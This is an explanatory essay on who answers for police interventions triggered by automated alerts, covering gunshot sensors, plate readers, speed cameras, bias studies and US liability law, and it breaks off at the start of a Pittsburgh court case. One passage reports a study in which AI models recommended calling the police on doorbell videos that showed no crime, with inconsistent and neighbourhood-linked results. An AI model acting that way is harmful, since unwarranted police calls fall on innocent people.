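# Who Answers When Police Act on an Automated Alert

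## How an alert becomes a stop, and what it means to answer for one

An automated alert is a message from a computer system that a person, vehicle, sound or piece of text may need a response. Microphones on street lights report suspected gunfire to police. Roadside cameras read number plates and compare them with a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles. Face recognition software compares people in a street or shop with a watchlist of photographs, and other software searches security video for the outline of a gun. An intervention is what people do to someone in response to an alert, such as stopping, searching or arresting them, making them leave a shop, or passing their name to the police.

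Police have always acted on tips, alarms and descriptions, but automated alerts differ in their scale and in the number of organisations behind each one. A company (the vendor) builds the system and often runs it. A police force, school, shop or other agency (the operator) pays for it and acts on the alerts. When police intervene by mistake, the person affected usually meets only the officer. Whether the mistake reflects a bias, and whether anybody has to answer for it, depends largely on decisions other people made, some of them months earlier and in another city.

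### From the sensor to the street

Few systems include every step below, but most follow a similar order. The operator first decides where to put the sensors, often with the vendor's advice. That choice determines who can set off an alert, since a neighbourhood without microphones produces no gunshot alerts. Placement also affects accuracy. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021), a review of automation in policing, cites an ethnographic study of police face recognition in London and South Wales in which camera position and the quality of watchlist photographs both influenced the results.

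Software then gives each sound, image or plate a score, such as how closely a face resembles a stored photograph or a noise resembles recorded gunfire. The vendor's engineers chose the model and the examples that trained it. A score of 0.9 does not in general mean a 90% chance that the match is right, although it is easy to read it that way. The system sends an alert only when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real targets but produces more false alerts, so whoever sets it decides how many false alerts to accept for each extra target caught. Sometimes the vendor sets the threshold, and sometimes the operator can change it.

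Plate readers and live face recognition, unlike gunshot and weapon detectors, also need a list to compare against. Officers, clerks and other agencies add the entries and are supposed to remove them when a car is recovered or a warrant withdrawn. If nobody does, police can still stop the wrong driver even when the camera reads the plate correctly.

At some vendors, an employee then listens to the clip or looks at the image, often for only a few seconds, and either passes the alert on or dismisses it. The operator may have its own reviewer, such as a school security official or an officer in a control room. A dispatcher then turns the alert into a call, choosing its priority and wording, and can leave out a doubt that the reviewer noted. The officer who hears "shots fired" over the radio does not know that the software gave the sound a middling score. The officer still decides how to approach,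 what to check first, whether to draw a weapon, and whether to stop anyone.

An inquiry into a bad stop would need evidence from all of these steps, and different organisations hold it.

| Step | Record it can leave | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Audio, image or video, with time and place | Vendor or operator |
| Score and threshold | The score, the software version, the setting in force | Vendor |
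| Comparison list | The entry, its author, the date of the last check | The agency that made the entry |
| Vendor's reviewer | The decision, the time it took, any notes | Vendor |
| Operator's reviewer | A log entry or message | Operator |
| Dispatcher | Call log and radio recording | Police or emergency call centre |
| Officer | Stop or arrest report, body camera video | Police |

Any of these may be missing, sometimes for good reasons. Adensamer and Klausner give the example of the European Union's border database, which checks travellers' fingerprints. Its governing regulation makes no provision for storing the result of a check, which fits the principle that agencies should keep as little personal data as possible. But a traveller whom the system has wrongly matched then has no stored result to correct, and so no claim to a correction under data protection law.

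### The stop that an officer begins

In a stop without an alert, the same officer may notice someone, judge the behaviour suspicious, and act. In *The New Surveillance Discretion*, Joh (2016) calls the freedom to decide whom to watch "surveillance discretion". American constitutional law hardly restricts it. Police need no particular grounds to watch one person on a pavement rather than another, and the legal standards apply only once they detain or search someone. Joh suggests that courts and scholars tolerated this partly because an officer can watch only so many people. Software removes that limit and produces suspects no officer had thought to look for.

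A stop prompted by an automated alert can leave far more evidence than one an officer makes on his own judgment. The record of the officer's own stop is mostly the report he writes afterwards, together with any body camera video. Nobody logs the people he looked at and let pass, so it is hard to establish whether he treats similar people alike. But the evidence behind an alert is scattered, and the choices that matter most may look like technical settings. In a talk announced by Umeå University, a researcher who interviewed and observed members of the Los Angeles Police Department similarly argued that data-intensive policing moves discretion to earlier, less visible parts of the process rather than eliminating it.

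An alert also changes how the officer sees the person on arrival. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes an officer who judged a young boy to be a pickpocket from what her screen displayed. The paper argues that a label in a database "solidifies" suspicion, making it feel like an objective fact about the person, even to officers who know that police databases contain many errors. It adds that officers can and do doubt what is on the screen.

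### Why most alerts can be wrong

They often have reason to. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 scans in a month, and 100 of them are of real targets. It catches 93% of the targets and gives a false alarm on one in every 5,000 harmless scans. Police receive 93 true alerts and about 200 false ones (999,900 harmless scans divided by 5,000), so about 68% of the 293 alerts are wrong.

In general, if *N* is the number of scans, *T* the number of real targets among them, *h* the share of targets caught and *f* the false alarm rate, then

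false share of alerts = *f*(*N* − *T*) / [*f*(*N* − *T*) + *hT*]

When targets are rare, *N* − *T* is very large, so even a tiny *f* can produce more false alerts than there are targets. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. The vendor in the example could truthfully advertise a system that is right in 99.98% of scans, even though two in three of its alerts are wrong.

The share of alerts that are false will therefore change if the operator moves the same equipment elsewhere. If the million scans included 1,000 real targets instead of 100, the device would send 930 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so only 18% would be wrong. The share also depends on the threshold. If a stricter setting cut false alarms to one in 50,000 but caught only 80 of the original 100 targets, about 20 alerts in 100 would be false, and the system would miss 20 targets instead of seven.

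Long comparison lists cause the same kind of problem. Adensamer and Klausner give the example of a fingerprint system with an assumed failure rate of 0.1%. A database of a million entries would produce around 1,000 false matches. The EU border system was projected to affect 295 million people in 2025, and a database of that size would produce about 295,000. They point out that confidence in fingerprints dates from a time when examiners compared a print from a crime scene with those of a few suspects.

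The harm from a high share of false alerts depends on what follows each alert. Two hundred false alerts in a month may be tolerable if an officer only takes a second look at a photograph and moves on, but not if each one brings armed officers to a car. Operators usually answer that a person checks the alert before anyone acts, and a good reviewer would help. A reviewer who dismissed 150 of the 200 false alerts and none of the true ones would reduce the false share from 68% to 35%.

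That assumes the reviewer judges independently of the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two errors it can cause. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when a guard overlooks a visible knife because the detector did not go off. In a commission error, people follow an automated warning without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong, as when an officer notices that the car ahead is a different model from the wanted one but pulls it over anyway. These errors are common in experiments. Skitka's volunteers made, on average, almost four of a possible six commission errors in a simulated flight task. The presence of a reviewer is therefore weak evidence that anyone judged the alert independently.

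### Retail and wholesale bias

False alerts may affect some people more than others. Adensamer and Klausner contrast the "retail bias" of individual human decisions with the "wholesale bias" of an automated system that many people must use. Their example is a caseworker, but it also applies to a police officer. If a caseworker unconsciously prefers people with asymmetrical eyebrows and handles twelve cases a day, 250 days a year, that preference affects about 3,000 people a year, some of whom may manage to avoid this caseworker. If the same preference is built into software that every caseworker must use, at thirty offices with ten caseworkers each, it affects up to 900,000 people a year, and they can't avoid it by seeing a different caseworker.

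The arithmetic is right, but the contrast is slightly overstated because it treats each caseworker's prejudice as independent. Officers in one force share training, targets and patrol areas, and may well share a bias too. In that case, the combined effect of their individual decisions is also very large. A single biased threshold or model is easier to correct than three hundred biased people, because an auditor can test it and an engineer can change it everywhere at once. But they may not do so, particularly when the operator believes that the machine is neutral. Adensamer and Klausner regard that belief as part of the danger, because it relieves people of the need to justify what they do.

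The two kinds of bias also mix in police alerts. Past policing shapes the data and the lists. Adensamer and Klausner note that people of colour are far more likely to be in fingerprint and DNA databases because police have stopped and arrested them more often. Officers then choose which alerts to pursue and how roughly to treat the people they stop. Stops could therefore be biased even if the system treated everybody identically, and officers who checked alerts could reduce the harm from a biased system.

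### Three ways of answering for a mistake

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still obtain redress. Under this definition, a police force that publishes its monthly number of alerts is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific person or body can question the figures and bring about consequences.

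Liability, which is narrower, is a legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise remedy it. A city can settle a lawsuit without any official having to explain the decision that led to it, and a police chief can face a hostile public hearing that costs the city nothing. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, whether or not any forum or court ever considers the case.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. He named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson 1980), and *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson 2004) reprints his statement of it. He found both of the usual solutions inadequate. One holds whoever is at the top of the hierarchy responsible, and the other holds the whole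 group responsible, the careful and the careless alike. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by asking whether each one helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Much of Thompson's work is about rejecting excuses. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines several that people in an alert chain might offer. An officer may plead that if she had not made the stop, a colleague would have. Thompson rejects this excuse because the colleague could use it too, and then nobody would be responsible. A chief may plead ignorance of the particular error. On Thompson's account, he is still responsible if he should have known that errors of that kind were likely, and a chief who has seen a false share of 68% should know. A dispatcher may say that the rules required her to send a car. Her limited options reduce her blame, but she still answers for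 how she used them, including how she described the alert. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. There is probably a clear answer to who left the recovered car on the hot list, though there may be none to who caused the wrongful arrest.

Even so, he concedes that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of the faults anyone can find in its members. He proposes making named people responsible in advance for the organisation's design. They would monitor its procedures and correct or report defects, and if they failed to, others would know whom to blame. These overseers should be independent and well informed, but the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on it.

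Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, doubt that the original problem of many hands is so deep. They argue that conclusions about what is impossible "in principle" come too quickly and arise mainly from the method of analysis. For alerts, much depends on whether the vendor kept the score and the reviewer's decision, since with those records it is often possible to tell who did what. Without them, the problem is real in practice, even if Braham and van Hees are right about the theory.

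A different worry is that blame will fall on someone too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who has limited control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish describes how early coverage of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant dwelt on human error. The operators had shut off pumps that they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had put up with a recurrent fault in the pipes for weeks. She finds a similar pattern in the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer fly the plane and disengaged, and the pilots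 stalled it. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish limits the claim in two ways. It concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not cover legal liability. Also, not every automated system produces a crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians had no way to see the fault, the publicity came only after months of inquiry, and the manufacturer took the blame.

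Adensamer and Klausner argue that employees should not have to answer for a system's discrimination if they neither control the system nor have the means to check it. In their words, "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." This could excuse the police officer who acts on an alert, who may seem the obvious person to hold responsible as the nearest human and the one on the video. If managers, programmers and quality controllers also escape responsibility, they call the result a responsibility vacuum. To prevent one, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, offer organisations a questionnaire covering who decides to introduce a system, who develops it, uses it, secures it, manages its data and evaluates it. It helps organisations identify tasks for which nobody is responsible, and people who must answer for a part of the system without the authority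 to change it.

However, the principle about scope also applies to what an officer can control. She cannot inspect the model, but she can read a number plate again, look at a face, ask a question, or keep her gun holstered. She has more time and options than the Air France pilots had in their last four minutes. It makes sense to hold her accountable for those choices, and to hold others accountable for the false alert that sent her.

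### The American rules on stops and lawsuits

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts, beyond a hunch, that point to criminal activity. To pat the person down for weapons, the officer also needs reason to think the person is armed and dangerous. An arrest requires probable cause, a stronger standard, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed or is committing a crime. Courts have not set a percentage for either standard, so a false share of 68% does not by itself settle whether an alert justifies a stop. Both standards also depend on what the officer could reasonably believe at the time, so a stop can be lawful even if the alert behind it was false.

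Someone who thinks that a police officer violated the Constitution can sue for damages under a federal statute, Section 1983. The officer may then claim qualified immunity, which protects individual officials unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In *Zorn v. Linton*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) reversed, by six votes to three, an appeals court that had relied on a 2004 decision to let an excessive-force claim against an officer proceed. According to the *Zorn v. Linton* page on SCOTUSblog, a news site about the court, the unsigned opinion was issued on 23 March 2026, and the majority held that officials keep their immunity unless they could have read the relevant cases beforehand and known that these ruled out their "specific conduct". There may be few such cases about a new kind of alert, so an officer whom the public blames, as Elish's account would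 predict, may still not have to pay the injured person any damages.

Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but they have a different protection. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city does not have to pay merely because it employs the officer who broke the law. The claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train officers can count if it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights. A standing instruction to treat every alert as a confirmed crime would be a policy, but a single mistake by a dispatcher ordinarily would not. State-law claims, such as negligence or false imprisonment, follow rules that vary by state. Suits against vendors mostly rest on other areas of law.

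A claim against the city also requires an underlying constitutional violation. If a careless vendor or an outdated list misleads an officer who then acts reasonably, there may be no violation, and the person wrongly stopped can have no federal claim against the officer or the city.

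## Speeding tickets: cameras compared with police officers

Cameras and police officers both enforce speed limits, so speeding is a good offence for comparing them. The law sets a numerical limit, and researchers can now measure how fast people drive whether or not anyone stops them. Most studies of police stops lack that baseline.

Chicago has one of the largest camera programmes in the United States. A roadside unit detects a speeding car and photographs its number plate. Illinois law requires a person to review every such event. The vendor's staff review it first, then the city's finance department makes the final decision and posts any ticket to the car's registered owner. This review screens out many events. *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), a report for the city, found that only 28% of speed camera events in 2019 were enforceable violations. An officer, by contrast,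 chooses a car to stop, walks up to the window, and may give a warning, write a ticket or begin a search.

### Drivers on the same road

Earlier research usually compared the drivers police stopped with the residents of the surrounding neighbourhood, which is misleading where much of the traffic is passing through. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, instead compared them with the people using each road. They estimated who drives where using a model built from mobile phone locations, which covered 46 million trips in the Chicago area on a representative day in 2020, before the pandemic (Dean, 2024, *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police*). They then compared these estimates with nearly 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 tickets from about 160 cameras, all from 2019.

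On a road where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of the police stops. They were about 1.2 times as likely as other drivers to get a camera ticket and about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police. On a road where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under half of the camera tickets and accounted for fewer than 20% of the stops.

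The gap is large, but the cameras and the officers were mostly not enforcing the same rule. Speeding accounted for only 3% of traffic stops in the Chicago records that Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*. Levinson (2024), one of Xu's co-authors, writes in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* that over half of the city's stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment. Drivers with little money may well have more broken lights and expired registrations, and in Chicago they are disproportionately Black. In the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024), Levinson concludes that differences in offending alone cannot explain the stops, but he says this assumes that racial differences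 in other traffic offences resemble those in the offences cameras record. If they don't, part of the gap reflects the condition of people's cars, although someone in the police department still chose to spend officers' time on faults such as broken tail lights.

The researchers also identified drivers' race differently in the two datasets. For stops, they took it from the police report, but for camera tickets they used a cruder method, inferring it from the census tract (a small statistical area) where the city mailed the ticket. The slight excess of camera tickets among Black drivers remains unexplained. In the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, study co-author Nebiyou Tilahun suggests that a factor the researchers did not examine, such as drivers' ages, may be responsible.

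### Drivers at the same speed

*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) avoids the problem of unlike offences. It studied 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. The drivers' phones reported their positions every few seconds, and the researchers calculated speed from the distance between consecutive readings. They analysed 19.4 million readings and matched the drivers to state records of speeding citations and accidents. For each citation, they looked for the reading that had probably prompted it, favouring fast readings close to the time of the stop. The data included drivers whom police had not stopped, and the speeds did not come from officers' reports.

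Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23 to 34% more in fines. White and minority drivers had similar rates of accidents and repeat offences, so the researchers found no sign that officers were responding to a real difference in danger. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), study co-author Justin Holz concludes that at least some officers prefer to enforce the law against minority drivers.

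Holz infers that motive by ruling out other explanations, so it is less certain than the finding of unequal treatment. The sample contained only about 1,400 citations, because Lyft drivers have good reason to drive carefully. The largest estimates are about one extra citation in 28 years of full-time driving, though the gap may well be wider among people who speed more. The researchers also had to infer race for most drivers, using a model based on the drivers' photographs and other details. Random mistakes in those inferences would tend to hide a gap rather than create one.

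The Florida study did not examine cameras, and the Chicago study did not hold behaviour constant. Together they make a good case that officers treat similar drivers less equally than cameras do, but they do not show that replacing officers with cameras would spread the burden of enforcement evenly. Bias can affect who is flagged among people who behave alike, where a city puts its cameras or patrols, and what happens to people once they have been flagged. The location of cameras matters a great deal, and Aggarwal's team recommend that they be "appropriately located".

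### Where the cameras and patrols are

Suppose a city has one camera on a wide road and one on a narrow street, and 10,000 drivers pass each. On the wide road, 80% of drivers are Black, and 3% of drivers of every race speed. On the narrow street, 20% are Black, and only 0.3% of drivers of every race speed. Neither camera makes a mistake. The first produces 300 tickets, 240 of them for Black drivers, and the second produces 30, six of them for Black drivers. Black drivers make up half of all the drivers but receive about 75% of the tickets, even though their share of tickets on each road matches their share of drivers there.

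Real tickets in Chicago follow a similar pattern. The news organisation ProPublica analysed 3.1 million speeding and red-light camera tickets issued to city residents from 2015 to 2019. Postal areas with a Black majority contained 27% of households but received 38% of the tickets. These areas received about four tickets per household over the five years, compared with fewer than two in majority-white areas. Yet the city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods.

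In its January 2022 report, ProPublica described two cameras about 20 miles apart, both on roads with a 30 mph limit. One is in West Pullman, a majority-Black neighbourhood, on a busy four-lane road beside a steel plant, with a pavement on only one side. The other is in a whiter and richer area, on a two-lane street with painted crossings and a concrete island that drivers must steer around. In 2020 the first camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, and the second issued five. The ten park-zone cameras with the most such tickets were all on four-lane roads, and six of them were in majority-Black census tracts. Of the ten with the fewest, eight were on two-lane streets. Two of those ten were in majority-Black tracts.

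These results are compatible with Xu's, because Xu and colleagues compared tickets with the drivers on each road, whereas ProPublica compared them with the households in each neighbourhood. Sutton and Tilahun did both kinds of analysis. They found no statistically significant difference in tickets per passing vehicle between cameras in majority-Black and majority-white areas after adjusting for features such as the density of nearby roads. But that adjustment removes some of the differences in the built environment that drivers in Black areas face. For example, the 13% of red-light cameras within 350 feet of a motorway issued 32% of the tickets. About 21% of the red-light cameras in majority-Black areas were that close to a motorway, compared with 10% in majority-white areas.

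Sutton and Tilahun found that majority-Black areas still received more tickets per household after they accounted for the number of nearby cameras, family size, jobs and other rough indicators of how much people drive. They suspect that residents of these areas travel further or take routes with more cameras, but they had no data on individual journeys. Areas with fewer chain grocery stores also received more tickets, which is consistent with residents having to drive further for errands.

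Whether this is bias is debatable. The drivers did break a posted limit, and the city says it ranks possible sites by their crash records. Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, so removing the cameras could make the same neighbourhoods less safe. Sutton and Tilahun estimate that speed cameras reduced crashes causing injury or death by 12%. But the city is also responsible for the roads, and if it narrowed them or added crossings, fewer people would speed and be fined. It is also hard to defend the tickets on safety grounds at 16 of the 101 locations in the study, where crashes rose markedly above the number the researchers would have expected without a camera.

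Police patrols create the same problem, and it is probably worse. Cai and colleagues used driving data from 270,000 people in ten US cities, including Chicago, and found almost no relationship between a neighbourhood's racial make-up and how much people speed there. Yet in each city, areas with 10% of the population accounted for 56% to 76% of speeding stops. After adjusting for actual speeding, they estimated that an area where 75% of residents were not white had about 20% more speeding stops than one where 75% were white. This was an average, and the cities differed widely. Police in Mesa, Arizona, enforced speed limits more heavily in non-white neighbourhoods, while police in Houston enforced them more heavily in white ones.

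### What a ticket costs

A camera ticket in Chicago costs every driver $35 for going 6 to 10 mph over the limit and $100 for anything faster, and late penalties can raise these fines to $85 and $244. Sutton and Tilahun found that residents of low-income areas incurred late fees on 46% of their tickets, compared with 17% in upper-income areas. In some majority-Black tracts, payments for camera tickets came to 1.5% of all household income over four years.

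ProPublica interviewed Rodney Perry, a 28-year-old who had left his job to start a business that involved more driving. In 2021 he received eight speeding tickets, five of them for going only 6 or 7 mph over the limit, and three red-light tickets. He paid some of the tickets, but penalties raised the rest to more than $700. The city clamped his car, and he had to borrow money from his sister to get it released. A richer driver could have paid all eleven tickets on time and kept the car.

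An officer's stop can have far worse consequences than a camera ticket, including a search, an arrest or violence. Levinson is right that a camera ticket carries no risk of a roadside encounter escalating. He also says cameras have no racial bias, which goes too far if he means more than that they apply the same limit to everyone on the road. Verra Mobility (2024), the vendor of Chicago's speed cameras, cites Xu's study under the phrase "Cameras Enforce Fairly". The study supports that claim for drivers on the same road, but it did not cover late fees or clamped cars.

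The city, not the vendor, sets the threshold for a ticket, and its officials had to explain that choice in public. Sutton and Tilahun had shared early evidence of the racial disparities with the city by April 2020. Six months later, Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed lowering the threshold for camera tickets from 10 mph over the limit to 6. The city council agreed, and the change took effect in March 2021. When ProPublica asked why the city had gone ahead, Lightfoot's policy chief, Dan Lurie, said that traffic deaths were at "epidemic levels". In July 2022, ProPublica reported that nobody had yet done an extensive analysis of whether the lower threshold saved lives. The research the city cited covered an earlier period. By then the city had announced reduced fines and some debt relief for low-income drivers, and an alderman was trying to repeal the lower threshold.

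This comes closer to accountability, in Bovens's sense, than most police stops do. The threshold was a single number, a named mayor proposed it, and the council could reverse it. The 70% of stops on an evenly mixed road resulted from thousands of separate choices by officers and commanders, with no comparable decision behind them.

### Suspicion has no posted limit

These comparisons rely on the speed limit. An auditor can check a camera's reading against the limit and see whether drivers who went equally fast were treated alike, but has no similar standard for "suspicious" behaviour outside a house.

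In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested how AI models handle that kind of judgement. They used 928 short videos that owners of Amazon's Ring home cameras in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York had shared publicly in 2019. Paid annotators recorded what each video showed. About 39% showed a theft, a break-in or an attempted break-in, and the rest showed people doing things like waiting at the door or talking to the resident. The researchers gave three language models that can interpret images up to ten frames from each video. They asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called, and repeated each question three times.

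| Model | "Yes, a crime is happening" | "Yes, call the police" | "Yes, call the police" when the video showed no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (refusals excluded) | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | about 45% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | about 45% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the question about the police roughly 80% of the time, so its figures are based on far fewer videos. All three models recommended calling the police much more often than they identified a crime. About half of Gemini's recommendations, and nearly three in five of Claude's, were for videos in which the annotators saw no crime. Those shares would probably be higher in everyday use, because ordinary doorbell footage contains far fewer crimes than this sample did. In mostly non-white neighbourhoods, Claude recommended calling the police for 45.4% of the videos with a crime and 45.1% of those without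 one, so its advice there was almost unrelated to whether a crime had taken place.

GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even though the researchers did not tell the models where a video came from. This result allows for the activity, the time of day and the person's skin tone and gender. Darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police, so an audit that looked only at skin tone would have missed the neighbourhood difference. But the unadjusted rates for harmless videos were similar in white and non-white neighbourhoods, and when a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in white ones (65% against 52%). The direction of the bias depends on the comparison, and there is no agreed standard for choosing one.

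The models also disagreed with each other, giving different kinds of answer for 30% to 77% of the videos, depending on the pair. If a security company had used one of these models to decide when to call the police, its choice of model would have determined whether many of the people at the door had the police called on them.

The percentages are out of date because the companies have long since replaced all three models. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still uses one of Jain's GPT-4 examples to illustrate this kind of inconsistency. Jain and colleagues also did not ask people the same questions. They think residents would be unlikely to call the police over harmless visits as often as Gemini and Claude recommended, but without that test the study cannot show whether the models were more biased than a neighbour or an officer. A newer model may well describe the scene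 more accurately, but someone would still have to decide what a stranger must do at a front door to justify sending the police, and write that down clearly enough for an auditor to check.

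## Gunshot sensors in Chicago and Pittsburgh

A gunshot sensor reports only a noise and a location, so police have to work out who, if anyone, fired a gun there. The best-known system in the United States is ShotSpotter, made by the California company SoundThinking. Chicago was its largest customer until the mayor had the microphones turned off in September 2024. Pittsburgh's use of ShotSpotter led to a ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court in May 2026.

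### From a bang to a patrol car

Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source must be about 170 metres closer to the first. The places that fit that description form a curve on the map. A third microphone produces a second curve, and the bang came from near the point where the two cross. The system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives.

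Software discards noises that are clearly not gunfire and sends the rest to a reviewer at the company. The reviewer listens to the recording, looks at its waveform, and either publishes an alert or dismisses the noise. In a document described by the Associated Press, the company asks reviewers whether the waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether they are 100% certain of gunfire. The company aims to alert police within 60 seconds of the shot.

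In Chicago, a police analyst passed the alert to the city's emergency call centre, which sent officers at the same priority as for a gun crime in progress. Officers with the app on their phones could also respond without waiting for a dispatcher.

The alert contains no description of a suspect, so the officer still chooses whom to stop. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, reproduces several officers' reports. In one, officers driving to an alert stopped a speeding car near the location and found a loaded gun under the driver's seat. In another, officers responding to an alert of a single shot beside a building stopped a man who walked out from the side of it. He had an open can of alcohol, a pipe and some crack cocaine, and they arrested him for the drugs.

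### What police found when they arrived

The inspector general examined 50,176 alerts that Chicago police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Denver's police department has since published figures showing 25,217 alerts between January 2020 and June 2026, according to CBS News in *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026).

| Outcome | Number | Per 100 alerts |
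|---|---|---|
| Chicago: alerts with evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1 |
| Chicago: alerts with at least one recorded stop | 1,056 | 2.1 |
| Denver: alerts with shell casings found | 6,672 | 26.5 |
| Denver: arrests | 655 | 2.6 |
| Denver: firearms recovered | 721 | 2.9 |

The two cities measured different things, so the table does not show that ShotSpotter worked better in Denver. Chicago also had no recorded outcome for 8,346 of its alerts. Excluding them raises the share of Chicago alerts with evidence of a gun crime to 10.9%.

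Most alerts in Chicago therefore took up police time but did not lead to a recorded stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after the other 1,056 alerts, with as many as seven people stopped after a single alert. They patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The true number of stops is probably higher, because the inspector general could count only reports that carried the same event number as an alert.

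Another 1,366 of the remaining stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter. The inspector general's staff read a sample of 72. In ten of them, officers who were not responding to a particular alert cited the area's history of alerts as a reason to stop or search someone. One officer, "on patrol in an area known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications", approached a car parked more than 12 inches from the kerb and patted down a passenger who had adjusted his waistband and whose hands trembled. Another patted down a man who had raised his middle finger at the police and had something heavy in his hoodie pocket. Neither man had a weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who ran from officers and threw a gun onto a roof.

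If the sample is typical, about 190 of the 1,366 reports relied on an area's alert history in this way. That would be a small share of the city's stops, but the practice lets errors accumulate. Unless somebody corrects the record, an alert set off by fireworks counts toward a street's history as much as one set off by a gun. A street without microphones has no alert history, however many shots people fire there.

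### Between 0.5% and 91%

In Chicago, 91% of alerts led to no evidence of a gun crime. Critics often treat this figure as the share of alerts that were false, but it is best read as an upper limit on that share. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking replies that missing casings do not prove that nobody fired a gun. The shooter may have picked them up or used a revolver, which does not eject them, and witnesses may have left before the police came. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to 911 calls about gunfire.

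SoundThinking reports 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company commissioned from the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics, explains how it calculates these figures. When police report a possible error, SoundThinking reviews the incident and decides whether it was one. Errors include shots the system missed and shots it placed more than 25 metres from the true location. On this basis, Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.69% and a false alert rate of 0.36% for the 672,496 alerts published from 2019 to 2021.

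An alert that nobody complains about therefore counts as correct. An officer who finds an empty street at 3 a.m. has little reason to file an error report, and usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) make this criticism and argue that customer complaints can't replace rigorous testing. Edgeworth checked whether the customers who gave the least feedback were inflating the accuracy figure, and found that leaving them out lowered it by less than one percentage point. But that check only compares customers with one another, so it could not reveal errors that nearly all of them leave unreported.

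Edgeworth quotes a statistic from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, that people do not report 88% of gunfire to the police. This statistic has a similar problem. The Brookings researchers used ShotSpotter's data to count the gunfire, so any false alert would look like a shooting that nobody had reported.

Some evidence suggests that the company's false-alert rate is much too low. According to Hall's *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system*, the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that opposes the technology, studied Boston police records and attributed 10% of alerts to fireworks and 16% to other noises, such as backfiring vehicles, balloons and garbage trucks. If that is right, about a quarter of Boston's alerts were false, some fifty times the company's rate. Officers at the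 scene may have guessed at some of those causes. A better test would be to set off guns and fireworks at known times and places without telling the reviewers.

### *Commonwealth v. Foster*

At about 2 a.m. on 17 September 2019, Officer Nathan Powers of the Pittsburgh police received an alert of one gunshot near 1439 Hoffman Street, in a residential neighbourhood. On his way, he received a second alert, of four more shots at the same address. He testified that he arrived 10 to 15 seconds later. Jamar Foster was in the driver's seat of a parked car with its headlights on, and Tiffany Towns was beside him. Powers saw nobody else on the street.

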